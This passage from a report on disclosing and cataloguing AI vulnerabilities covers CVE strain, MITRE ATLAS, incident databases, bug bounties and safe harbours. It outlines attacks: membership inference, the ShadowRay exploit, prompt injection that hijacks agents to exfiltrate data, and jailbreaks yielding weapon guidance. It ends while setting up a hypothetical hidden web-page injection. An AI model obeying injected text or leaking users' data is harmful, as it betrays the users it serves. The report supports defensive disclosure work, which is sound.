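A growing number of CVE records describe flaws that an AI tool found. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reportedly found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities during testing, including several in Linux. These flaws are in ordinary software and don't belong in a count of AI vulnerabilities. The two groups can overlap if an AI tool finds a bug in AI software such as Langflow.

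Flaws found by AI affect how flaws in AI are handled, because both go through the CVE system. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that by mid-April people had submitted 18,247 CVEs in 2026, 27.9% more than in the same period of 2025. Jerry Gamblin, then at Cisco, expected 70,135 by the end of the year. In February, FIRST, an association of incident response teams, had forecast about 50,000.

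AI probably accounts for some of this growth, but it's hard to say how much. Submissions were already rising quickly before the newest tools appeared, and the number of CNAs grew from about 120 in 2020 to 502 in March 2026. At the July forum, Ben Edwards of Empirical Security reported signs of a recent increase in CNA publications. He also noted that people still have to check a finding before it becomes a CVE record, so a jump in discoveries doesn't lead to an equal jump in records.

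The people who check vulnerability reports are under strain. Some participants in the CVE Program forum said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Many reports were duplicates or false alarms, and the wrong ones increasingly looked professional. Others said AI helped them write records and reproduce flaws, though usually not enough to make up for the extra work. The organisers treated their poll as a trial run, and nearly half the participants worked on receiving and validating reports, so the poll may overstate how widespread the problem is. Volunteers who maintain open-source software, which includes much of the software for building AI applications, reported little relief from automation.

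Rising submissions also led NIST, in April 2026, to start prioritizing known exploited flaws, critical software and software used by the federal government in the NVD. It moved its backlog of records published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, but it will do so only as resources allow.

None of these rules mentions AI, but they will affect AI products unevenly. The exploited Langflow flaw automatically qualifies for enrichment, while a flaw in a little-known agent framework probably doesn't, even if a company depends on that framework. A record that isn't enriched might lack the machine-readable product data that normally comes with enrichment and helps scanners match a flaw to installed software. It might also lack a weakness type, though the one NIST added in the Proofpoint case was nearly useless.

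Prioritising known exploited flaws also favours attacks that somebody notices. A break-in through Langflow may leave a strange program running on a server. Model extraction is much harder to notice, so even if it happens often, the flaws behind it may never reach CISA's catalogue or get priority in the NVD.

CNAs could fill part of the gap by writing better records. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who oversees CISA's work on the CVE Program, wants companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to be better represented in the program. These companies know their products well, but they have an interest in making flaws look minor, and NIST now usually leaves the severity score to the CNA.

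NIST hasn't settled on a long-term design for the NVD. ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) describes a request for public comments, open until 13 October, on whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are still good enough. Some participants in the July forum had already complained that inconsistent product names make it hard to tell which customers a flaw affects.

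### Listing what is inside an AI system

Better records won't help operators who don't know which models they are running. A software bill of materials addresses a similar problem for ordinary programs by listing each program's components, so that when someone finds a flaw in a library, the program's owner can check whether the program uses that library. An AI bill of materials would extend the list to models and data.

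*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes documenting a model's name, version, architecture, training data, software dependencies and intended limits of use. This documentation would be combined with a new AI vulnerability database. Each database record would have 15 fields, including the root cause, the affected products, how an attacker could exploit the flaw and how to reduce the risk.

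Their example is a membership inference attack on two cloud services, Google Prediction API and Amazon ML. The attacker trains several "shadow models" on similar data and observes how they respond to examples they have and haven't seen. A further model learns to recognise the difference, and the attacker applies it to the real service's answers. The record recommends three defences:

- Return only the few most likely classes.
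- Round the probabilities.
- Train with differential privacy.

This record is more useful than most CVE records. A company that runs its own model could round the model's probabilities without retraining it, although differential privacy would require new training. The record also lists the attack's requirements, which are repeated queries and full lists of probabilities, so an operator whose model returns only a label can rule it out.

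Other parts of the example show how difficult the scheme would be to use. It treats two companies' services as one system, then names Facebook as the model's creator, so a scanner couldn't reliably match the description to anything. The severity score is 9.0, or critical, although the training data in the example are the MNIST images of handwritten digits, which are already public. The same attack on medical records could be very serious. Fazelnia and colleagues' own example supports their view that severity scoring for AI still needs research.

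Suppliers must also be willing to provide an AI bill of materials, and those who won't name their algorithms are unlikely to describe their training data. Government pressure may help. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the US National Security Agency and its partners advise organisations to require both kinds of bill of materials, or equivalent documents. A large buyer can require this by contract, but a small company using a cloud provider's standard terms probably can't.

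Organisations that train their own models can trace the effects of a reported problem without waiting for a supplier. A bank, for example, could list the datasets and pretrained models behind each of its fraud detectors. If someone later reported that an attacker had poisoned one of those datasets, the bank could quickly find out which detectors to retrain.

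## Catalogues of attack techniques and incidents

Catalogues of attack techniques collect descriptions of attacks, and incident databases collect accounts of harm that has already happened. Neither depends on version numbers or patches, so a bank that finds a weakness in its in-house fraud model could warn other banks by describing the attack. But readers have to work out for themselves whether their own systems are at risk.

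The best-known catalogue is MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, MITRE built it with Microsoft and others. It started in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and got its present name in 2021. The original project described attacks on machine learning in the style of ATT&CK to help security analysts orient themselves, according to Rubinlake's *MITRE ATLAS*. Siva Kumar and colleagues had asked for something similar after their 2020 interviews.

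### What ATLAS contains

ATLAS has four main kinds of entry:

- A tactic is a goal that the attacker pursues at some stage, such as gaining initial access or stealing data.
- A technique is a method of reaching that goal. Some techniques have sub-techniques. For example, "AI Agent Context Poisoning" has one for corrupting an agent's memory and another for corrupting a single conversation thread.
- A mitigation is a type of measure that could stop one or more techniques, such as logging queries to a model.
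- A case study tells the story of one attack and links its steps to techniques.

MITRE (2021) reported in its October 2021 release notes that 14 of the 16 tactics came from ATT&CK, so an analyst who already used ATT&CK would have recognised most of them. According to *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024), analysts have also been able to load both catalogues into one viewer since 2024.

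Links between individual techniques are less complete. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) covers 333 ATT&CK techniques, and ATLAS publishes explicit cross-references for only 33 of them. Many of the other 300 may not need an AI version, but a hospital's analyst has to work out which ones do.

ATLAS has grown quickly, especially in the past year. The table combines MITRE's 2021 notes and its *Updates* (2025) with two second-hand counts. One is from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites ATLAS's changelog, and the other is from EC-Council, which trains and certifies security professionals.

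| Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 15 | MITRE |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 | MITRE |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 | Vectra AI |
| August 2026 | 16 | 170 in all | – | 35 | 57 | EC-Council |

The figure of 170 almost certainly includes sub-techniques, because the two together already came to 140 in November 2025.

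*Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, covers several that ATLAS did not list in mid-2025. They include prompt stealing, where an attacker recovers the prompt behind a product's output, and Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing the bits next to them. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for thin coverage of harmful content, attacks that combine text with images or sound, and systems of several agents. MITRE has since added more techniques for agents. Cisco also objects that ATLAS relies on documented attacks and doesn't look ahead. This is a limitation for someone planning a new product, but an analyst who already has too many alerts may prefer a catalogue that leaves out speculation.

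### Reading a case study as a defender

The ShadowRay case study describes attacks on Ray, open-source software that spreads AI workloads over many machines. In late 2023, Ray's developers were dealing with several newly reported vulnerabilities. One was that the Jobs API, through which users send work to the machines, did not check whether the sender had permission. People disagreed about whether this was a vulnerability or a feature, so security scans left it out. Unknown attackers then exploited it for seven months.

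Colter and colleagues give only an outline of the attack, but a defender could turn it into a series of checks:

1. **The way in.** The attackers sent jobs to Ray from outside. The defender finds out whether the organisation runs Ray and whether strangers can reach the Jobs API. A clean vulnerability scan doesn't settle this.
2. **Running code.** The attackers could run any job they liked. The defender looks through past jobs for any that nobody recognises.
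3. **Theft.** The attackers could reach sensitive information on the machines. The defender lists the passwords and keys that a job could have read, and changes them.
4. **Mining.** The attackers used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. The defender looks for unexplained processor use and unusually high cloud bills.

Nobody attacked a model in this case, and a responder who knows nothing about machine learning could carry out all four checks. The case also shows that attackers can hijack machines while specialists argue about whether something is a vulnerability. Colter and colleagues report an estimate of almost $1 billion for the hijacked machines and computing time, but they don't explain its basis.

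### Which techniques attackers have used

In September 2025, ATLAS added a label for the strength of the evidence behind each technique:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in research.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Users can now filter the catalogue by these labels, so practitioners who suspect that attacks on models happen only in laboratories can start with the realized techniques and leave the rest for later. By these definitions, copying Proofpoint's spam model counts as demonstrated, because security researchers did it.

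It is easy to infer too much from these labels, though. A technique can cover a broad range of attacks, so one crude attack might earn it a label that seems to apply to much more elaborate versions. For example, fraudsters wearing masks and researchers computing gradients both try to evade face-recognition models, but only the use of masks is well documented outside the laboratory. A single incident is also enough for a technique to be labelled "realized", so the label doesn't show how common the technique is. An attack that victims rarely notice, such as model extraction, could stay at "demonstrated" however often criminals use it.

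Colter and colleagues, who worked on ATLAS, say that the case studies they added came from real attacks or realistic red-team exercises. The 57 case studies are therefore not all criminal attacks. People often describe them all as real attacks, however. CyberDefenders calls them "real attacks on real systems", and EC-Council and Vectra AI both write of "real-world case studies".

### The Secure AI project

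Much of the recent growth in ATLAS comes from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in June 2024. Its members have included JPMorgan Chase, HCA Healthcare, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike. Many of them run AI systems as well as study them, so practitioners supply some of the material in ATLAS.

Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit the project with helping to develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. Many of the techniques concern language models and agents. For example, attackers can look for things that language models tend to invent, such as the name of a software package, and publish something harmful under that name.

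Members also collected evidence for techniques that ATLAS already listed. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton did this for membership inference. In one of its examples, researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 pieces of its training data for about $200 in queries. They then used membership inference to separate the real training text from text the model had made up. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, contributed a case in which its researchers hid ransomware inside ResNet18, an open-source image-recognition model. The practical lesson from this case is to check a downloaded model file before loading it.

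Through the project, MITRE has also sped up updates to the ATLAS catalogue, which are now monthly, and produced a first "Rapid Response Report", a quick analysis of a new incident for defenders who can't wait for a full case study.

Perhaps the most practical addition is a set of scripts for practice attacks. The first ones try prompt injection against an organisation's own chatbot so its security team can see whether anyone notices. The project team planned to publish the code on GitHub and connect it to Caldera, MITRE's tool for automating such exercises, but had not yet done so in May 2026. Nearly all the named members are large companies, and a start-up without a security team will probably find the scripts harder to use.

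### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects reports of harm involving AI. Sean McGregor started it with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI and modelled it on aviation, where learning from accidents has made flying much safer. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), it is mainly for product managers, risk officers and engineers. Krawczyk and colleagues report that it held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports in March 2026. Reports outnumber incidents because several news articles often cover the same event.

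The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It had more than 16,600 entries in July 2026, against more than 1,500 for AIID, according to an updated version of *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024). The monitor also records hazards, events that could plausibly have led to harm, and each database has its own rules for what to include, so the gap does not show how many incidents AIID misses. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cautions researchers about these differences, but argues that even a database that overcounts probably gives a lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported.

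Neither database requires an incident to involve an attacker. AIID's entries include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a face-recognition match that contributed to a wrongful arrest. Such cases can help a risk officer decide whether to buy a similar system, but a security analyst has to filter them out to find the attacks.

AIID is difficult to search by type of attack. Nearly every record gives the date, the system, the organisation that used it and the people harmed. The fields for the attacker's intent and the technical cause are optional, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that most reports leave them empty. An analyst who filters for poisoning will therefore miss any case that nobody labelled. The databases also depend mostly on news coverage, which is a much better source for car crashes than for stolen models.

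### How many incidents match the research

Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, checked how often the attacks that academics study appeared in these catalogues. Their report grew out of a July 2022 workshop for security specialists, researchers, lawyers and officials. Of the 15 case studies in ATLAS in September 2022, only one, the poisoning of the chatbot Tay, looked like a real attack of a type standard in academic research.

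AIID had only four incidents with a tag for deliberate or expected harm:

- Someone poisoned an image search so that it returned antisemitic pictures. This was the only clear match.
- Traders manipulated trading algorithms in the 2010 "flash crash", though they may not have intended the crash.
- One incident concerned blockchain security and had nothing to do with AI.
- One was a deepfake that its makers published to warn people about deepfakes.

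These numbers fit the view that real attackers mostly use other methods, but they are weak evidence for it. Musser and colleagues think ATLAS severely undercounts attacks on deep learning because victims don't want the publicity. Many security teams also lack the expertise to recognise such an attack. The test was also strict. For example, the criminals who used a deepfake app against a Chinese tax system were certainly evading a model, but their method doesn't look much like the ones in most papers.

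Krawczyk and colleagues cite another 2022 study that found 89 real attack scenarios in ATLAS and AIID. Most of them presumably came from AIID, because ATLAS was far too small at the time to have supplied them. Musser and colleagues found only one attack in AIID, so the study that found 89 must have defined an attack more loosely.

No later count seems to use the same test. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) draws on 1,130 AIID incidents up to December 2024, but it compares them with the problems AI companies list in their disclosure policies. It also defines security broadly, including discrimination and misinformation. So the 2022 figures are still the best available, and they predate the public release of ChatGPT and most of the attacks on language models and agents that ATLAS now lists.

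### Sharing incidents in confidence

Several people at the 2022 workshop, from both industry and government, wanted to exchange information about attacks regularly but had nowhere to do it. Musser and colleagues blame this on bureaucracy, company policy and culture. Some participants thought that flaws in AI attract more attention than ordinary ones, and that this gives companies a reason to keep quiet about them or even to avoid looking for them.

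They also disagreed about how the lack of patches should affect disclosure. If a company can't fix a flaw, describing it publicly may mostly help attackers. But users then have more need to know about it, because they must decide whether to live with the risk. A confidential scheme is a reasonable compromise because it gets the information to at least some defenders without publishing it.

MITRE launched one in September 2024, called AI Incident Sharing, with more than 15 companies, and announced it on 2 October. MITRE (2024) explained how it would work:

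1. Anyone can submit an incident through a public website. It can be an accident as well as an attack.
2. MITRE removes identifying details and protects the information.
3. A group of trusted contributors receives the result.
4. MITRE considers the submitter's organisation for membership of that group.

The partners included FS-ISAC, through which financial companies already share warnings about attacks. The reports follow STIX, a standard format for threat information, so members' security software should be able to read them. The bank with the vulnerable fraud model could use such a report to describe the attack to other banks without identifying itself.

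The membership rule gives companies a reason to contribute, since those that report an incident may get to see incidents reported by others. But a company that has never noticed an attack has nothing to submit, even though it may need the warnings most. Also, the more detail MITRE removes from a report to keep the victim anonymous, the harder it may be for readers to tell whether they run the same kind of system.

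In May 2025, *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) listed faster incident sharing as one of four goals for the project's second year. A year later, Cunningham and Dotter reported in detail on new techniques and practice attacks but gave no figures for the confidential incident-sharing scheme. The scheme could be busy without any public sign of it. But MITRE could publish the number of reports and members without exposing anyone, and a company deciding whether to describe an embarrassing attack would want to know how many others had done so.

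### Describing incidents in the same way

Two victims of the same attack may describe it so differently that nobody connects the reports. Bieringer and colleagues designed a standard form to prevent this. They began by asking 12 experts, in calls of 30 to 60 minutes, what they would want to know about an incident.

The form separates the vulnerability from the incident, because one vulnerability can lead to several incidents and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. The vulnerability part covers the model, its intended use, and where its data, weights and code came from. The incident part covers what the attacker could access, which defences were already in place, what damage followed, and whether the same thing could happen to other systems. This information could help other defenders, for example by letting a company avoid buying defences that failed elsewhere.

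Three of the authors tested the form by independently describing five incidents from existing databases. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which for two sets of answers A and B is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is the number of answers the two people share, divided by the number of different answers they gave between them. If each gives three answers and they share two, there are four different answers and J is 0.5. The authors' average was 0.71. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55, so the authors recommend using language models to help people fill in the form but not to replace them.

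An average of 0.71 is encouraging, but it comes from five incidents and from people who had helped write the form. They disagreed most about the type of harm and about whether an incident could happen to other systems. The second disagreement matters more here because readers rely on that answer to judge whether their own systems are at risk.

Early reviewers found the form bureaucratic and said it asked for things a reporter might not know or want to share. It doesn't yet cover AI agents or systems with several models, though the team was consulting another 20 experts about agents in early 2026. Even so, the European standards body ETSI chose it in late 2025 as the basis for a standard on exchanging information about AI incidents. The EU's AI Act requires some model providers to report serious incidents, so there may soon be more first-hand reports.

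### What analysts still have to work out

Krawczyk and colleagues reviewed sources of threat intelligence for AI and judged ATLAS and AIID the most mature and reliable. But they still lack much of what an analyst needs for daily work, including ways to detect an attack.

ATT&CK's guidance on detection has improved a great deal. The October 2026 release has 706 techniques and sub-techniques for ordinary business systems and 703 detection strategies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). It also has 1,770 analytics, which describe more specifically what to look for. ATLAS has nothing comparable that is easy to find. The description of ATLAS's data files, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, lists tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies but no detections. Analysts can write their own detection rules. For the technique in which an attacker gets an agent to send data out through one of its tools,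 a rule might raise an alarm whenever an email assistant reads an incoming message and then immediately writes to a new outside address. But someone has to think of that rule, make sure the assistant logs its actions and find out how many false alarms the rule causes.

Indicators of compromise are also scarce. These are traces of an attack, such as the address of an attacker's server or the hash of a malicious file (a short code computed from the file's contents). ThreatQ's *MITRE ATLAS CDF User Guide*, a manual for importing ATLAS into a threat-intelligence platform, lists attack patterns, incidents and vulnerabilities among the imported data, but no indicators. Krawczyk and colleagues found a few elsewhere, mostly hashes and addresses connected with malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face.

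Hashes are useful for blocking known files, but changing a single byte of a file changes its hash. Krawczyk and colleagues therefore suggest "fuzzy" hashes, which stay similar when a file changes slightly. Malware analysts already use them. Their review includes no tests of fuzzy hashes on models, and a legitimate retrained copy of a popular model might look as similar to the original as a malicious copy does. Using signs inside a model, such as suspicious parameters, to detect tampering is still a research idea.

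The text of a prompt injection can serve as an indicator. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on websites reuse a small set of templates, so searching for known phrases would catch many of the crude ones. Training a better detector requires good examples, and many public collections are poor. HiddenLayer assessed 11 of them and recommended four. One it rejected has 602,000 samples but no labels separating attacks from harmless text.

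The catalogues also don't show which attacks are common, and incident counts don't fully solve this problem. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) draws on a collection of 7,714 incidents. It could classify 6,639 of them, of which 6,297 (95%) came from databases of software vulnerabilities. As with counts of CVE records, a ranking of threats based on these numbers would partly reflect how much effort researchers had put into finding each type of flaw.

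Mitigations have a similar problem. If T is the set of techniques in ATLAS and M the set of mitigations, ATLAS supplies a relation

R ⊆ T × M

in which a pair (t, m) means that mitigation m is relevant to technique t. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) uses this relation to generate rules for checking a system automatically, which is much easier to keep up to date than writing every rule by hand. But ATLAS describes mitigations in general terms, so someone still has to decide what counts as proof that one is in place. For "AI Telemetry Logging", is it enough to record that a query took place, or must the log include the text of the query and the model's answer?

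The relation also doesn't record how well m works against t. "Guardrails for Generative AI" is a sensible mitigation to list against prompt injection, but a company could install guardrails and mark the technique as covered without knowing how many injections still get through.

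## Where a researcher can report a flaw in an AI system

Catalogues help defenders learn about known attacks, but someone who finds a new flaw in an AI product needs to reach the people who can fix it. With ordinary software, the finder usually writes to the vendor's security team or submits the flaw to its bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports. Many AI companies have similar channels, but it's harder to predict whether they will accept a report of a flaw in a model.

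### What companies say they accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, by Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh, examines how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outsiders. The researchers chose the companies from product lists from the market research firm Gartner, to avoid firms that only advertise AI. For each company, they looked for a security.txt file (a standard file listing a website's security contacts), checked the main bug bounty platforms and searched the web.

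A search found no reporting channel at 96 of the vendors (36%). Some may have one, but an ordinary person who finds a flaw would probably have just as much trouble locating it. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a formal policy but paid nothing, and 8% gave only a contact address. The share without a visible channel was only 8% among model providers, but 68% among companies selling data science and machine-learning platforms, which many practitioners build their models on.

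Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Those policies referred to particular types of flaw 140 times, as either in scope (the company will consider a report) or out of scope. The table shows some of them.

| Type of flaw | Mentions in scope | Mentions out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data or functions | 19 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
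| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples (evasion) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of the mentions, not of the vendors. The 90% for model extraction means nine acceptances and one refusal. Even if nine different companies were behind the acceptances, that is about 3% of the 264 vendors. (The paper gives slightly different percentages for harmful output and hallucination in some places. The table follows its counts.)

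Most of the other vendors don't say whether they accept such reports. The study found 115 vendors that accept reports but hadn't updated their policies to cover AI. One was Cursor, which makes a programming tool and has fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through a prompt injection. The bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd have added AI categories to their submission forms, so a researcher can select "prompt injection" and send a report even to a company that hasn't said whether it accepts them.

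Companies that exclude a type of flaw mostly say that it has no demonstrable security impact or that the model is behaving as expected. Google argues against accepting jailbreak reports on the grounds that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. This argument is reasonable when someone gets a chatbot to be rude, but much weaker when the user obtains instructions for a weapon, because the victims would be other people.

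Content problems are the largest gap. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation accounted for 41% of the public incidents involving these vendors, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about them. Piao and his colleagues recommend that companies at least track such problems through a separate channel, though they don't argue that bounties should cover them.

The study also compared old versions of the policies and found 205 AI-related changes between December 2018 and August 2025. In the first, Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. In 2023, Google and Microsoft became the first to explicitly accept reports of model extraction, seven years after the first academic paper on the attack. Policies have changed much faster since then, so the counts are already somewhat dated.

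### Bounties and their conditions

These policies can change quickly. In 2025, OpenAI excluded problems with its models from its security bounty and directed them to a separate, unpaid channel. In March 2026, it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that might not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The program covers attacks that use someone else's text to hijack a user's AI agent and make it leak information or do something harmful. It also covers other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, leaks of proprietary information, and ways around its account controls.

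A hijacking attack must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. This helps OpenAI's staff confirm a report, but it excludes some attacks that could do real damage. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An injection that works 10% of the time is far below OpenAI's threshold. But an attacker who puts it in 20 emails has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

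OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks, but the company occasionally runs private campaigns for the most dangerous kinds, and researchers have to apply to join. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) required them to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also requires an application. It covers jailbreaks that get past the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic grades these jailbreaks on an internal scale.

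Participants in both companies' programmes must sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Anthropic's terms forbid them to reveal jailbreaks without its permission, even after it has fixed them. These restrictions matter a lot when a flaw affects several companies, because it isn't clear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company under these terms may then warn another.

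Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that no other leading developer offers a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. One case doesn't show how often this happens, and both work for organisations that would benefit from better channels. But anyone can check the exclusions and the NDA terms in the companies' own documents.

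A more open arrangement already exists for one type of jailbreak. Anthropic launched a programme for reporting jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks, along with a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The programme doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. They would like the same terms for chemical and biological risks, where a leaked jailbreak could do more harm but telling every affected company is also more important.

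Pay for AI flaws is otherwise fairly similar to pay for ordinary ones. The Edinburgh study found public reward information for 33 bounties, 20 of which paid the same rates for both. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

### Legal protection for testers

Testing someone else's model can break its terms of service. The terms may prohibit "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and a cautious researcher might take either to cover a series of test queries. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists three main obstacles to outside testing: a lack of legal protection, too few reporting channels, and no culture of reporting.

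The usual way to protect researchers from legal action is a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take such action against those who test in good faith. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel's summary of a paper with 34 authors, says the promise should hold unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the company's rules for testing. The full paper also provides legal wording that companies can adopt.

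The Edinburgh study found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. About one in five of all vendors, including those with no policy, offered a safe harbour.

Even where a company offers a safe harbour, it may not cover the flaw a researcher has found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies often exclude jailbreaks from their standard security channels, so the protection attached to those channels may not clearly apply. Researchers who report jailbreaks to these companies may therefore go without legal protection as well as payment. A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it, so someone testing five companies' models needs one from each.

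Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of the ten US state bills it reviewed includes a safe harbour for good-faith security research that uses an advanced AI model. The bills come from seven states, and four are now law. They place duties on large developers and create no new offences for researchers. Disclose.io is mainly concerned about people who use a model to test other systems. It infers that developers with a legal duty to prevent cyberattacks will refuse more security questions, including legitimate ones. Connecticut's law handles this best because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, which excludes authorised tests. Developers can still refuse to help with those tests.

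Some testers have started to set their own terms for disclosing flaws. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, published its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. Under the policy, it normally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw. Developers that don't offer a safe harbour, or that have retaliated against researchers, may get no advance notice.

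For behavioural flaws, such as a tendency to flatter or manipulate users, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer first, partly because there may be no quick fix and people could use the information to choose a safer product. AEF-1, an industry standard for independent evaluators, now requires them to publish a disclosure policy. Transluce's policy has a significant exception, since the NDAs that evaluators sometimes sign to get special access to a model can override it.

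### Twelve reporting systems compared

Researchers can also report flaws to organisations that don't make models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, of which Anthropic and Google had one each and OpenAI had two. The other eight were three databases of AI failures (AVID, AIID and AIAAIC), Mozilla's AI bug bounty 0DIN, and the systems of CERT/CC, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, MITRE and the OECD. The OECD's is a framework that some governments use internally, so the public can't submit anything through it yet.

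Only three of the 12 reporting systems allowed anonymous reports. Eight, including three of the four run by companies, had a process for coordinating with other organisations. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw, so these processes may not lead to much coordination in practice. The comparison mostly reflects the second half of 2025. Anthropic has since closed the programme it covered and now takes reports through its bug bounty.

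They identified five recurring problems:

1. **Finding the right channel.** Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Even fewer knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE.
2. **Knowing what is in scope.** Google, for example, defines four types of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bounty. The systems also classify harms in different ways, so a report written for one may not fit another.
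3. **Providing the right details.** The forms had between seven fields (OpenAI's security bounty) and 53 (MITRE). A long form helps the recipient judge how urgent a flaw is, but it also discourages people from reporting. Most forms asked only for the model's name, although developers also need the version and whether the finder used the website, the programming interface or another company's product.
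4. **Passing reports on.** The organisations had no common format that software could read. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, which can change how quickly a company needs to act.
5. **Handling illegal material.** If a model produces sexual images of children, keeping or sending the evidence can itself be a crime. Only AIID's form gave guidance on this.

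The third problem is the hardest to solve because the people who find flaws and the people who receive reports want different things. When the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, the first group generally asked for shorter forms, while the second asked for more detail.

### One report for several recipients

A flaw in one company's model often exists in others too. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* therefore proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports in a standard format and send them to everyone affected. Longpre and Appel want these reports to state how often the bad output appears, so that recipients can tell a rare accident from a reliable attack. Like Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, but unlike most company programmes, the centre would also handle safety problems that don't involve an attacker.

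FLARE-AI is an open-source attempt to build part of this. It works as follows:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.
2. The other answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30.
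3. The reporter selects the affected models, and the software suggests recipients. It adds the models' developers, and possibly CERT/CC for a security flaw or an incident database if someone has already suffered harm.
4. The reporter downloads the finished report or chooses who should receive it. Software at the receiving end can read the report and convert it to the organisation's own format.

CERT/CC has connected FLARE-AI to VINCE, the platform it uses to coordinate ordinary vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff and a specialised AI response team will review incoming reports and, where appropriate, contact the affected companies. They can also look for the same weakness in products the finder did not test.

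CERT/CC already had some experience with such cases, which Householder and colleagues described in a 2024 report on lessons from coordinating AI flaws. Longpre and colleagues conclude that coordinators have started to include AI in their normal work, but that the AI field still makes little use of them. They also mention that a model's behaviour is probabilistic and that a hosted model can change without notice, two difficulties familiar from the debate over CVE identifiers.

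### A flaw in five companies' models

Suppose a researcher writes a paragraph that, when hidden in a web page, makes AI assistants send the user's conversation to an outside address. It works on assistants from five companies, each with its own model. The companies are invented, but their channels are typical:

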